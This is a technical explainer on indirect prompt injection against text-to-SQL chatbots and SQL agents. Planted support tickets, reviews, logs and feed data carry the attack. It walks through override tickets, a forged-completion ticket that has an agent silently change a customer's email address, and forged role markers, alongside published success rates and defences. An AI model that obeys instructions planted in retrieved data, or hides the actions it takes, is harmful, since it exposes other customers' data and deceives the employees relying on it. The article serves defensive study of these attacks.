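# Database records written by outside users as an attack surface for LLM chatbots and text-to-SQL tools

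## How a chatbot answers a question from a database

Text-to-SQL uses a large language model (LLM) to turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language programs use to request data from relational databases. Companies build chatbots on it so that staff who don't know SQL can ask about orders, customers or complaints. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, cites industry figures that roughly two-thirds of workers worldwide have business intelligence software available to them, while only 21% are confident in handling data.

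A chatbot of this kind answers questions using database rows, some of which were written by strangers, such as a customer's support ticket, a shopper's review, or a product description from a supplier's data feed. The model receives the text of these rows together with the developer's instructions and the employee's question, and a sentence in a row can change what the model does next. An *outside user* is a person or system that can get text into the database without being trusted by its owner. The *asking user* is the person who questions the chatbot, usually without knowing what the rows contain. A *planted record* is a row that an outside user writes to influence a model that later reads it.

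A small online shop will serve as the running example. Its database has three tables:

```
customers(id, name, email)
orders(id, customer_id, total)
tickets(id, customer_id, status, body)
```

Customers write tickets through a form on the shop's website, which saves their text in `body`, a free-text column. A support employee asks a chatbot on an internal page what customers are complaining about in the open tickets.

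### From question to answer

Dave and colleagues define the text-to-SQL task formally. Given a question *q* and a schema *S* (the list of tables and their columns), the system looks for the most probable query:

Q̂ = arg max_Q Pr(Q | q, S)

In their example, the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes a query that counts the rows of an orders table whose year is 2023. The definition doesn't mention rows, and a tool that only translated questions into queries, using a schema with no row data, would never handle anything a customer wrote. The chatbot is exposed because it also has to run the query and put the result into words.

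*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in an early version of LangChain, a software library that connects LLMs to databases and other tools. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but the order of the steps is still a good guide to the simpler chatbots. In the shop example, the steps are as follows.

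The program starts from a prompt template. The template tells the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL (a common database system), to query only the columns it needs and to limit the number of rows. It has gaps for the schema and the question, and it lays out a script of four fields: question, SQL query, SQL result, answer. The program fills the gaps and sends the text to the model, which continues it with a query:

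```sql
SELECT id, body FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open' LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain makes the model stop as soon as it begins the result field. Otherwise the model would invent a result and an answer, since those fields come next in the script. The program then extracts the query from the reply and runs it through a service account, the one database login that the chatbot uses for everybody. The database returns the matching rows. It treats the ticket bodies as strings and does not act on their contents.

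Next the program converts the rows into text and appends them to the prompt under the result field:

```
[(41, 'The lid of the teapot was cracked.'), (44, 'Still no parcel after two weeks.')]
```

It sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which fills in the remaining field with the answer that customers report a cracked teapot lid and a late parcel.

By this point the prompt contains text from the developer, the employee and two customers, and only brackets, commas and quotation marks show where the customers' words begin and end. In an older LangChain tutorial, *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data*, the answering step is a short function that joins an instruction, the question, the query and the result into a single piece of text and sends it to the model. How much of that text comes from outside users depends on the query. If the employee had asked for the number of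 open tickets, the result would have been one integer, with no customer text.

### Chains and agents

The design described so far is a *SQL chain*: the chatbot runs one query per question and then writes the answer. The developer's code sets the order of the steps, and the model cannot add one. This makes a chain rigid. LangChain's older tutorial points out that it will run a query even when the user types "hello", and that it cannot handle questions that need several queries. The rigidity also limits a planted record, which arrives after the only query has already run. The record can distort the answer, but the program has no further step in which it would run a second query. (A chatbot that keeps the conversation in its prompt weakens this limit, because the ticket is still there when the employee asks the next question.)

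In a *SQL agent*, the model decides the order of the steps. The program offers a set of tools, and the model picks one, receives its output, and chooses again until it writes an answer. LangChain's current tutorial, *Build a SQL agent*, teaches only this design. In its example, the model is asked which genre has the longest tracks on average in a digital media store's sample database. The model lists the eleven tables, requests the schemas of two, submits a draft query to a checking tool (itself a call to an LLM), runs the query, and reports that "Sci Fi & Fantasy" has the longest tracks, averaging about 2.9 million milliseconds. If the database returns an error, the model receives the message, rewrites the query, and tries again.

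In the tutorial's code, the tool that returns a table's schema also returns three sample rows with every column, so row text can enter the prompt before the model has written a query. An agent built this way for the shop could therefore receive three complete tickets, including the customers' text, while working out how many are open. The same question is harmless in a chain that gives the model only the schema.

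Developers accept the loop because hard questions need it. Dave and colleagues describe Spider 2.0, a benchmark of 632 problems from real enterprise work, whose databases often have more than a thousand columns. Many of its tasks require a system to inspect the schema, run partial queries, examine the results and fix its mistakes. The loop also means that the model reads text from database rows before it has finished writing queries. In LangChain's tutorial, the main restraint on those queries is a sentence in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that forbids statements that insert, update or delete data. The query tool itself sends the database whatever SQL the model produces. The tutorial describes its tools as demonstrations unfit for production and warns that narrow database permissions "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risks.

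### Instructions and data in one prompt

Prompt injection uses text to make an LLM application depart from its developer's instructions. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker types instructions to the model as its user. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places them in data that the model reads, and may never use the chatbot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the indirect form with a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the tool follows it. A ticket containing instructions on how the shop's chatbot should answer works the same way.

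LLMs are vulnerable because they don't separate instructions from data. David C describes instructions as things a database engine does, and data as something it stores or uses in a query. An LLM instead breaks the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's rule about row limits and the customer's remark about a teapot go through the same computation, which doesn't mark the customer's sentences as text that the model may report on but must never obey.

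The agent in LangChain's current tutorial keeps the developer's instructions, the user's question and the output of each tool in separate messages labelled by role. These labels help, and model developers train models to give some of them more weight than others. But the labels also reach the model as tokens, so models learn to respect them only as a tendency, with exceptions. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make one, and he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. His argument, based on the design of current LLMs, gives a reason to expect some failures, but it takes experiments to find out how often a particular model will follow instructions in a particular ticket. Practitioners still treat the problem as unsolved. OWASP, a non-profit body for software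 security, kept prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### SQL injection and its remedy

Web developers met a similar confusion of data and instructions almost thirty years ago in SQL injection, where an attacker supplies input that the database executes as part of a command. PortSwigger's *SQL injection*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, also uses a shop as its standard example. The shop's program builds its query by putting the category name from the visitor's web request between two quotation marks. If the visitor includes a quotation mark in the name, the string ends early and the database parses whatever follows as SQL. Adding a comment marker after the quotation mark makes the database ignore the rest of the query, including the condition that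 hides unreleased products.

The attack can also be delayed. In *second-order SQL injection*, also called stored SQL injection, the application saves the attacker's input without harm, and another part of the application later fetches it and pastes it into a query. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024), which follow a 2006 classification by Halfond, Viegas and Orso, distinguish this form by the separation in time and place between the injection and the attack. PortSwigger explains that developers who handle input safely on its way into the database can still introduce this flaw, because they later trust the data as coming from their own tables.

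A planted ticket works the same way. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) observes that a malicious record aimed at a chatbot does no harm when it is inserted, only when another user's question retrieves it. Stored SQL injection needs a fragment of code that fits the syntax of a query the attacker usually cannot see, but a ticket can be plain English because the model translates it into code. The paper calls the model a "mediation layer" because it usually creates no new flaw but carries the attacker's influence to a component, such as the database, that trusts the model's output.

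For SQL injection there is a thorough remedy, the *parameterised query* or prepared statement. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the value will go:

```sql
PREPARE by_status (text) AS
  SELECT id, body FROM tickets WHERE status = $1;
EXECUTE by_status('open');
```

According to PostgreSQL's manual page *PREPARE*, the database parses and analyses the statement when it runs the PREPARE command and receives the value only with the later EXECUTE command, so the value can't change the statement's structure. If an attacker sends SQL code as the status, the database searches for tickets whose status is that exact string. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* states that when queries are written this way, the database will always distinguish between code and data, whatever the user types.

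A prompt template, like a prepared statement, is fixed text with named gaps, but the program fills the gaps before the model receives anything. This is the same string-pasting that parameterised queries replaced. An LLM has no earlier stage where the instructions are fixed so that the ticket can't change them. According to David C, parameterised queries work because they enforce a separation between instructions and data that the database engine already has, and an LLM has no such separation to enforce.

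Developers also can't rely on parameterised queries alone to secure the SQL that the model writes. According to PortSwigger, the query string must be a hard-coded constant with no variable data from any origin, and placeholders can stand only for values, not for table or column names. A text-to-SQL tool, however, writes a new query for each question. The model could put values into placeholders, but it would still choose the tables, columns and conditions, and its prompt may contain a ticket written by an outside user.

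David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its owner should plan for the trick to succeed sometimes and limit the damage. The shop's chatbot fits the description because it can read every ticket and every customer's email address, while the person who writes a ticket has no right to see other customers' tickets or addresses.

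### What the attacker can and cannot do

Earlier work on text-to-SQL attacks assumed attackers with different access. *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considered end users who type fragments of SQL into their questions and model suppliers who corrupt the training data. The first attack got six commercial applications to produce malicious SQL. The second planted hidden triggers in four open-source models, and the triggers worked every time. These attacks require access to the chat window or the model's training, which a customer who can only submit a ticket form does not have. Pedro and colleagues also considered attackers who submit data through ordinary web forms, and showed that the stored records could make the chatbot run queries when an innocent person used it.

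In this threat model, the attacker is in that third position, as an outside user of the shop who can send several tickets and write any text in their bodies. The attacker cannot change the model, the chatbot's code or prompt template, or the database's permissions and other rules. The attacker also cannot log in to the database, type to the chatbot or see its answers. The support employee is honest and asks ordinary questions.

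Within those limits, the attacker may want to falsify the answer the employee gets, make the chatbot run queries that read or change other customers' data, or send that data outside the shop. Knowing the table names would help but is not essential, because a SQL agent can look them up itself. The attacker cannot control when the employee asks a question or what it is about, and the ticket has no effect until its text is retrieved from the database and added to a prompt.

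## How an outside user's text reaches the model

A customer's ticket passes through several steps between the shop's web form and the chatbot's prompt. The form may shorten or alter it, a nightly job may copy it into other tables, a query has to select it from thousands of rows, and the chatbot's code has to turn it into prompt text. Any of these steps can stop a planted record, though developers mostly built them for other reasons.

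### Entry points

| Way in | Example of a field | Who supplies the text |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and sales-lead forms | lead description | any visitor |
| Support tickets | `tickets.body` | a customer |
| Reviews | review text | a shopper |
| Profiles | `customers.name` | the account holder |
| Logs | browser identification | any visitor's software |
| Partner feeds and imports | product description | a supplier or merchant |
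| Metadata | column comment | whoever defined the imported table |

The first four exist to collect text from the public, so an attacker can use them without a stolen password. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, count reviews and support tickets among the legitimate channels through which an attacker can write to a chatbot's stored documents. Text planted this way can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter on what those users type does not inspect it.

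The fields differ in size. In 2025, researchers attacked Salesforce's AI agent through the description field in the company's sales-lead form, which accepts 42,000 characters according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. A profile name field might hold only 50 characters, but its contents appear in more answers. If a shop employee asks for the ten biggest customers, the result will include `customers.name`, although the question is about sales figures.

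Logs are easy to overlook because software writes them. A browser requesting a page sends a User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the browser, and many servers store that line. A visitor can replace it with any other text. Tenable (2025), a security company, put instructions in this header, and Google's cloud platform logged them. Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, followed the instructions when a customer asked about the logs, even if the customer only asked which cloud function ran last. The customer would see the planted text only after opening a panel of additional details. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google has since fixed the flaw.

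Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list other log fields that an attacker controls, including web addresses, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames. Even when a login fails, the log records whatever the visitor typed as a username. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, describes a route through error messages. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application typically writes that input to its error log, so a company may store text that its own form rejected.

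Feeds and imports bring in text from business partners. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) describe a hypothetical merchant who puts instructions in the description of a matcha tea, which an agent reads when someone asks it to summarise the products. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that query databases and analyse the results, and treated outside data suppliers as possible attackers. They planted text in table cells, column comments and other metadata. A column comment is a note stored with a table's definition, for instance that `total` includes tax. A website visitor cannot write one, but importing a supplier's table definitions may also bring in the supplier's comments.

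### Storage and copying

The form and the database usually apply some checks. A column may have a maximum length, and the form may strip HTML tags and control characters to protect the browsers that later display the text. These checks rarely affect an instruction in ordinary English.

Escaping a customer's text for SQL doesn't change what the chatbot reads. If a customer writes that the lid didn't fit, escaping makes the SQL parser treat the apostrophe as part of the string rather than the end of it. The database then stores the sentence as the customer typed it, and the chatbot later retrieves it in that form. As Summers and colleagues point out, escaping is enough to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection, so an application with no SQL injection flaw can still store a planted record intact.

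Some attack texts depend on punctuation. For example, a form that strips angle brackets might damage a text that imitates the closing tag of a log. There is not yet enough evidence to rely on this. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs, and they say that truncation and normalisation (rewriting entries into a standard format) are among the features of real logs that could help or hinder an attack.

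Many companies point their analytics tools at a data warehouse, a separate database that collects copies of data from several systems. In the shop, a nightly job might copy the tickets there, and a second job might build a summary table with one column for the latest complaint about each product. That column would contain a customer's words, but the company would have named the column and its job would have written the row, possibly without the customer's ID. Deleting the original ticket would not delete the copies.

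Wang and colleagues tested a related route, in which an attacker uploads a document or semi-structured file containing false content and has the agent convert it into the company's data, where it distorts other people's analyses. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. On DB-GPT, an open-source agent, the attack succeeded in 20% of tests with each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On DeepAnalyze, which has its own small model, it succeeded in 76%. The shop's customers cannot tell the agent to convert a file, but a scheduled import has the same effect without a request.

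### Which rows the chatbot reads

Suppose the employee asks about recent complaints and the model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT id, body FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'open'
ORDER BY id DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

The first line determines which columns the model will read. LangChain's *SQL_PREFIX*, the default instructions for the library's SQL agents, also includes the rule to request only the relevant columns. This rule doesn't keep out customers' text when the question is about complaints, because the relevant column is the one that customers write.

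The filter in the second line lets a planted ticket through while the ticket is open. An attacker can also satisfy many other filters. The person who submits a form often picks the product or category, and a search for tickets that mention refunds will return any ticket containing that word.

The sort order matters because the table usually holds far more rows than the query returns. LangChain's instructions let the model sort by a relevant column to find the "most interesting examples", so the order can differ from one question to the next. Sorting by newest first favours an attacker, who can send a ticket at any time, whereas getting to the top of a list sorted by order value would require an expensive purchase. Without an ORDER BY clause, SQL guarantees no particular order.

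LangChain's *SQLite example*, an older guide, had a default limit of 10 rows and gives cost and maximum prompt length as the reasons. A low limit also shortens the time during which a planted ticket is easily retrieved, but the ticket remains in the table, and a question about last year's complaints could still retrieve it.

Some attacks fail because the planted text never reaches the model. When Wang and colleagues planted false facts directly in fields such as schema comments and analysts' notes, the success rate on DB-GPT was 8% with three of the four models and 16% with the other. They explain that such attacks often fail because agents don't reliably retrieve passive metadata during ordinary analysis. Most attacks on another agent, DataInterpreter, had low success rates because it often failed to connect its task to the database. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a model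 would resist the text, because the model may never have received it.

LangChain includes three sample rows with each table's schema, and the model receives them before it writes a query. The rows are meant to improve accuracy by showing, for example, whether a composer column contains full names or abbreviations. LangChain chose three after Rajkumar and colleagues found that number optimal and that more database content could lower performance. Other tools look up stored values for a similar reason. Dave and colleagues note that turning "John" in a question into the correct string for a query requires checking the database. If a tool does this by putting similar names in the prompt, a planted profile name can reach the model too.

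### From rows to prompt text

After the query runs, the chatbot's code converts the result into text. The Python version of LangChain produces a list of bracketed rows, as in the earlier shop example, while the guide for its JavaScript version, *How to deal with large databases*, shows JSON, a common text format for data. JSON's escaping rules keep a customer's quotation mark from ending a string early when a program parses the text. Like SQL's escaping rules, they don't protect the model, because it doesn't use a parser.

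The code may also cut long values. LangChain's database wrapper limits strings to 300 characters by default. It shortens a longer string to its first 297 characters, cuts back to the last space and adds three dots. This removes an instruction at the end of a long complaint, but an attacker can put the instruction at the beginning instead. The sample texts that Pandey and Bhujang print for their four types of attack are all shorter than 80 characters. The wrapper's function also returns non-string values unchanged, so a ticket body inside a JSON column may go through whole.

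### Four factors

For a planted record to affect one particular question, four things have to happen in order:

P(effect) = P(row retrieved) × P(text survives) × P(model follows it) × P(action permitted)

Each factor is conditional on those before it. The second, for instance, is the chance that the instruction is still intact in the prompt, given that the query returned its row. The usual defences act on different factors:

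| Factor | Defences that lower it |
|---|---|
| Row retrieved | narrower queries; database rules that hide rows |
| Text survives | length limits; screening; replacing free text with numbers or fixed categories |
| Model follows it | training; marking row text as data |
| Action permitted | read-only logins; limits on tools and destinations; human approval |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a SQL agent whose model never receives the query results, so text in the database cannot influence any LLM. This makes the second factor in the decomposition zero, and therefore the whole product zero. However, the agent can't judge whether the data are sufficient to answer the question, and the shop's employee would get a table of ten tickets to read instead of a summary.

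The fourth factor depends on the attacker's goal. A read-only login can reduce it to zero when the goal is to change orders, but has no effect when the goal is to falsify a summary, because the chatbot always has permission to write an answer.

Pandey and Bhujang's tests show the separate effects of the second and third factors. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise log entries recording attacks. Planted text that imitated the end of the log and then an official verdict spoiled 96% of the summaries. This fell to 75% when the prompt put each field between tags and described the contents as untrusted data, and to 27% when a scrubber also replaced suspicious phrases before the model received them.

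Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer, because a screen may catch the same texts that the model would have ignored. Shah planted 32 attack texts in cloud logs and gave them to agents that could run commands, with five trials per text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the planted command word for word in 52.5% of the 160 trials. Azure's Prompt Shield, a commercial screening service, flagged only the most blatant text, which GPT-4o had resisted in all five trials. Blocking that text would therefore have prevented none of the attacks that worked on GPT-4o. The screen would have let through 31 of the 32 texts, or 96.9%, and the model ran the command in 84 of the 155 trials with those texts, or 54.2%. Multiplying these two rates still gives 52.5%.

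### A worked example

The decomposition gives the chance for one question, but the chatbot may read the same ticket several times. Suppose the shop receives 50 tickets a day and employees ask 20 questions a day, both evenly spread, and each question makes the chatbot read the newest ten tickets. A ticket arrives every 0.48 hours, so a planted one stays among the newest ten for 4.8 hours. Employees ask a question every 1.2 hours, so the chatbot reads the planted ticket four times.

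Assume that the text always survives and that the attacker wants only a falsified answer, which makes the second and fourth factors 1. For a question picked at random from that day, the chance of retrieving the ticket is 4/20, or 0.2. If the model follows the instruction 5% of the time, the chance that the ticket affects that question is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If each reading is also independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

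1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The chance depends heavily on when the ticket arrives. If the employees ask all 20 questions during an eight-hour working day, a ticket that arrives as they start is read 12 times and has a 46% chance, while one that arrives just after they leave is not read at all.

The 5% is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. Shah tested eight models in April 2026 and found that agents ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in 8.8% of trials, which would give a 31% chance of running it at least once over four independent readings. Shah had told these agents to investigate and fix problems. When they were told to report their findings without carrying out any fixes, which is closer to what the shop's chatbot does, the rate fell to 0.6% for Opus 4.6 and 30% for Llama. Counting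 only exact copies of the command also understates the influence of the text. When told to fix problems, Sonnet 4.6 ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, but it ran none when the logs contained no attack.

An attacker can also send more tickets. If five of the day's 50 tickets are planted and sent 4.8 hours apart, one is always among the newest ten. All 20 questions that day then retrieve a planted ticket, and the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After three such days it is 95%. Sending all five together works less well because they all leave the newest ten within 4.8 hours, so only four questions retrieve them, for a total of about 16 readings. The chance of at least one success is then 56% if the model responds to each ticket independently, and no more than the original 19% if it always follows all the copies in a prompt or none of them.

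The weakest assumption here is that repeated readings of the same text are independent. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted one text in all five trials and followed another, which cited an invented company procedure, in all five. Devstral 2 also followed one text in all five trials, though its rate over all texts was only 15.6%. An average of 5% could therefore mean that one wording in twenty works nearly every time and the others almost never. In that case, a single ticket has a 5% chance of working whether the chatbot reads it four times or four hundred, and the attacker gains nothing by repeating the same text. The attacker does better by varying the wording. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of being effective, the chance that at least one works is 23% with five wordings and 64% with twenty.

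## Planted instructions that change answers or trigger queries

A planted ticket can harm the shop by spoiling the answer to the employee's question, or by making the chatbot do something extra, such as changing a customer's record, while still answering correctly. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, calls an attack *task-disrupting* if the attacker wants the user's task to fail or produce a wrong result, and *task-preserving* if the attacker wants the agent to complete the task correctly while also causing an unauthorised effect. An employee may notice a strange summary, but has no reason to check what else the chatbot did if the summary is correct.

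### Overriding the other rows

Suppose three tickets are open: one about the cracked teapot lid, one about the late parcel, and one in which an attacker tells the model to ignore everything else and report that there are no complaints. When the employee asks what customers are complaining about, the query returns all three tickets, and the model answers that nobody is complaining. The database and the query work correctly, and the failure occurs only when the model turns the rows into an answer.

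The attacker can make the instruction more convincing by copying a label from the chatbot's prompt. In LangChain's SQL chain, the query result field comes just before the answer field. If the ticket begins with the answer field's label, the text after it looks like the start of an answer, although it is still part of the query result.

An override can work after the model reads the ticket only once, so it can affect both chains and agents. An override aimed at an agent can also include a command. In the matcha tea example from Summers and colleagues, the planted text contains an instruction to ignore all earlier prompts and delete the users table, and the agent does both. Such a command is unrelated to the user's question, so the model may recognise it as out of place.

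### Imitating the agent's working format

In their 2023 preprint, Pedro and colleagues added a rule against changing data to GPT-3.5's prompt. The model refused when they typed a request to ignore the rules and delete a table. They then placed an invented exchange before the request, in which the chatbot had already carried out the same request successfully, with a query, a result and an answer in LangChain's usual order, and the model wrote the destructive query. The researchers concluded that the preceding context and the structure of the prompt heavily influence what the model does. They typed this attack into the chat window, but a database row can contain the same kind of fake exchange.

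The tested SQL agent kept its work in one growing text. At each step, the model wrote a thought, the name of a tool and an input for it. LangChain then ran the tool and appended the output as an observation. This repeated until the model wrote a final answer. A planted record arrives inside an observation, but its author can use the same labels that the agent uses to mark its steps.

Applied to the shop, the attack has these steps:

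1. The employee asks what customers are complaining about.
2. The agent looks up the tables and reads the open tickets, including the planted one.
3. The planted ticket begins like an ordinary complaint. The rest of its text imitates the end of a completed run, with a thought and a final answer. The attacker doesn't know the real answer, so the ticket contains only a placeholder for it.
4. The ticket continues with what looks like a new question from the user. It asks the agent to change a named customer's email address, then answer the original question again without mentioning this ticket. It also claims that the database administrator has approved the queries.
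5. The model writes an UPDATE statement for the `customers` table, and the program sends it to the database.
6. The model reads the tickets again and summarises the genuine complaints.

The attacker can now request a password reset and take over the customer's account. The forged final answer makes the model continue as if it had answered the employee's question and received another. It doesn't end the run, because LangChain looks for a final answer only in the model's own output. The attacker needs to know the customer's name but not the names of the tables, because the agent has already looked those up.

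This attack needs a SQL agent because the model writes the UPDATE statement after it has read the ticket. A SQL chain has run its only query by then, so the program would show the statement to the employee as the answer instead of sending it to the database. Researchers still build agents that can run such a statement. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in multi-agent systems, used a SQL agent built with LangChain and instructed to look at the query results before answering.

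Attackers can also imitate the format of agents that use separate messages labelled by role, where the old labels for thoughts and answers no longer match. In *ChatInject* (2025), the researchers planted text inside a tool's output and wrapped it in forged markers for the system and user roles. They copied the markers from the target model's chat template, the format that combines a conversation's messages into a single text. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes how to generate many variants automatically. Each imitates the end of a tool's output, a reply from the assistant and the user's next question, much like the planted ticket.

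The general technique also works outside databases. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) calls it a *completion attack*. The attacker supplies a plausible response to the user's request, so that the exchange appears finished, and then adds a new instruction. The paper's example is a CV that contains an invented assessment of the candidate, followed by an instruction to call that candidate the best for the job. The attacker can also combine the technique with an override, or add several invented exchanges before the new instruction.

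### The first experiments on SQL chatbots

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025, the conference version of the preprint), Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested both mechanisms on a job marketplace they had built. It had one table of users and one of job postings, and anyone posting a job could write its description. The chatbot's service account could run any SQL statement on any table, so the only protections were the model and its prompt.

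In the first attack, *answer manipulation*, the researchers planted a job description that told the model to report that there were no postings. In the second, a *multi-step query injection*, they used the imitation technique to change another user's email address. GPT-3.5 ran the chatbot, with the following success rates:

| Attack | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer manipulation | 100% | 60% |
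| Multi-step query injection | not possible | 100% |

The preprint reports 30 runs of each attack and the conference version reports 20, with the same success rates. When answer manipulation failed on the agent, the final answer either left out the planted posting or listed it with the others. The researchers don't explain why the attack failed more often on the agent. This may be because the planted text began with the label of the chain's answer field, while the agent used a different format.

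These rates come from repeated runs of texts that the researchers had selected as examples, so they measure how reliably a successful text works again, not the chance that an attacker's first attempt will succeed. In the preprint, Pedro and colleagues report that they also reproduced both attacks on a bookshop application. They planted the text as a product review in a database with about two million genuine reviews, and it took effect when the chatbot answered questions about reviews.

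### Other models and existing applications

The researchers then tried the attacks on seven models, recording whether they could make each attack work but not how often it succeeded. Answer manipulation worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. They couldn't test it on Tulu, which was too unreliable even in a chain. Guanaco could run a chain but not an agent, which left five models for the multi-step attack.

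The attack worked as intended on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2 it changed the victim's email address, but the model either revealed evidence of the attack in its answer or kept issuing UPDATE queries without answering. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complex instructions, not to the models detecting the attack. The attack could therefore be harder to notice on a model that follows instructions better, unless its developers have also trained it to resist planted text.

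GPT-4 was the most robust of the seven models, and attacks on it needed more elaborate planted text. The preprint lists the multi-step attack as unsuccessful on GPT-4, but the researchers got it to work for the conference version.

Two hired security analysts also attacked five open-source applications, which were installed locally to avoid harming real users. The analysts first practised on the job marketplace, then had up to three hours each per application. They tested four applications with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the fifth, Dataherald, only with GPT-4. Answer manipulation worked in all nine combinations of application and model.

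The multi-step attack applied to six of the nine pairs and worked in five. It didn't apply to Dataherald, whose code blocks queries that change data, or to either pair with Na2SQL, which runs only one query per question. In the sixth pair, which used GPT-3.5, the application sometimes crashed for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and the attack failed every time the application didn't crash.

The analysts found the multi-step attack the hardest because the planted text had to take over the task and overcome instructions against harmful queries, and some applications cut off long query results. The researchers also automated the attacks by training a small model, Mistral 7B, on their own attack prompts and allowing it up to 40 attempts per attack. It did worse than the analysts, succeeding at answer manipulation in three of the nine pairs and at the multi-step attack in two of the six, every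 time against GPT-3.5.

Results on such old models can't give a success rate for a chatbot built in 2026. However, the two applications that ruled out the multi-step attack did so through their own code, so this protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists planted instructions.

### A larger test in 2026

Wang and colleagues' June 2026 study is much larger and uses more recent models. It covers 14 attack techniques, each with 25 payloads (individual attack texts or sequences of requests). For each technique, an LLM generated five templates and adapted each to five databases, using their real table and column names. The researchers finalized all the payloads before seeing any results.

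They ran all 350 payloads on four open-source systems and on Databricks Genie Code, a commercial analytics agent. Google's BigQuery agent supports only SQL, so they ran 275 payloads on it. They also repeated the full set on the open-source system DB-GPT with three other models, which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

Half of the 14 techniques begin with content that the attacker plants or uploads. In the other half, the attacker is the user asking the questions. For example, an employee might ask for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total without the north. If only one taxpayer lives in the north, the difference is that person's tax. The shop's attacker cannot ask such questions, so a single success rate for the whole study would be a poor measure of how often planted tickets work.

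The techniques also differ in their goals. Some are meant to produce wrong figures or waste computing resources. Six are *hijacks*, which make the agent take unauthorised actions or produce outputs that violate its policies. Three of these six rely on planted data:

- In *query injection*, the attacker plants SQL in a cell or a column comment, and the model includes it in its next query. This resembles second-order SQL injection, except that the model does the copying.
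- In *code injection*, the attacker plants Python code or shell commands, for instance in a note or a file path, and the model includes them in code that it runs.
- In *privilege scope forgery*, the attacker plants a false claim about someone's identity or access rights, and the model acts as if it had wider permission.

The table gives the share of payloads that succeeded. The first four result columns are for different models on DB-GPT, and the last two are for the commercial systems.

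| Planted text | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | BigQuery | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| Python or shell code | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% | not tested | 0% |
| False access claims | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues grade hijacks on a five-level scale of "blast radius" and count level 1 or higher as a success. At level 0 the attack has no effect, and at level 1 the effect stays within a single response. At level 2 it persists through the session, at level 3 it reaches the container in which the agent runs, and at level 4 it reaches the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. The 44% for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the rate at which attacks had any unauthorised effect, not the rate at which planted SQL changed or deleted data.

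Of 150 hijack attempts against DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2, including those typed by the user asking the question, 61 succeeded. Of these, 16 affected only one response, 28 persisted through the session and 17 reached the container where DB-GPT runs its code. None went further, because the container is isolated.

With 25 payloads, each success adds four percentage points, so 44% means 11 successes and 24% means six. Small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The payloads also aren't fully independent. Five share each template, so a template that works on all five databases adds 20 points. With so few payloads, a single 0% doesn't prove immunity. A technique that really worked 10% of the time would still fail in all 25 independent attempts about 7% of the time.

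The Databricks results are stronger evidence because Databricks blocked all 75 payloads from the three planted-data hijacks. In many of the failed attempts, its agent cited the security or product policy it had to follow. The researchers suggest keeping such policies in the prompt throughout a session. But the test covered the whole commercial product, including its access controls, so the results don't separate the policies' effect from the model's.

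Three recent models resisted malicious users better than malicious data. With Sonnet 4.6 on DB-GPT, the success rate was 31% across the three hijacks planted in data and 12% across the three typed by the user. The rates were 27% and 16% for GPT-5.2, and 24% and 21% for Gemini 3 Flash. The pattern was reversed for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 39% and 43%. The comparison is rough because the techniques differ in more than the attacker's position.

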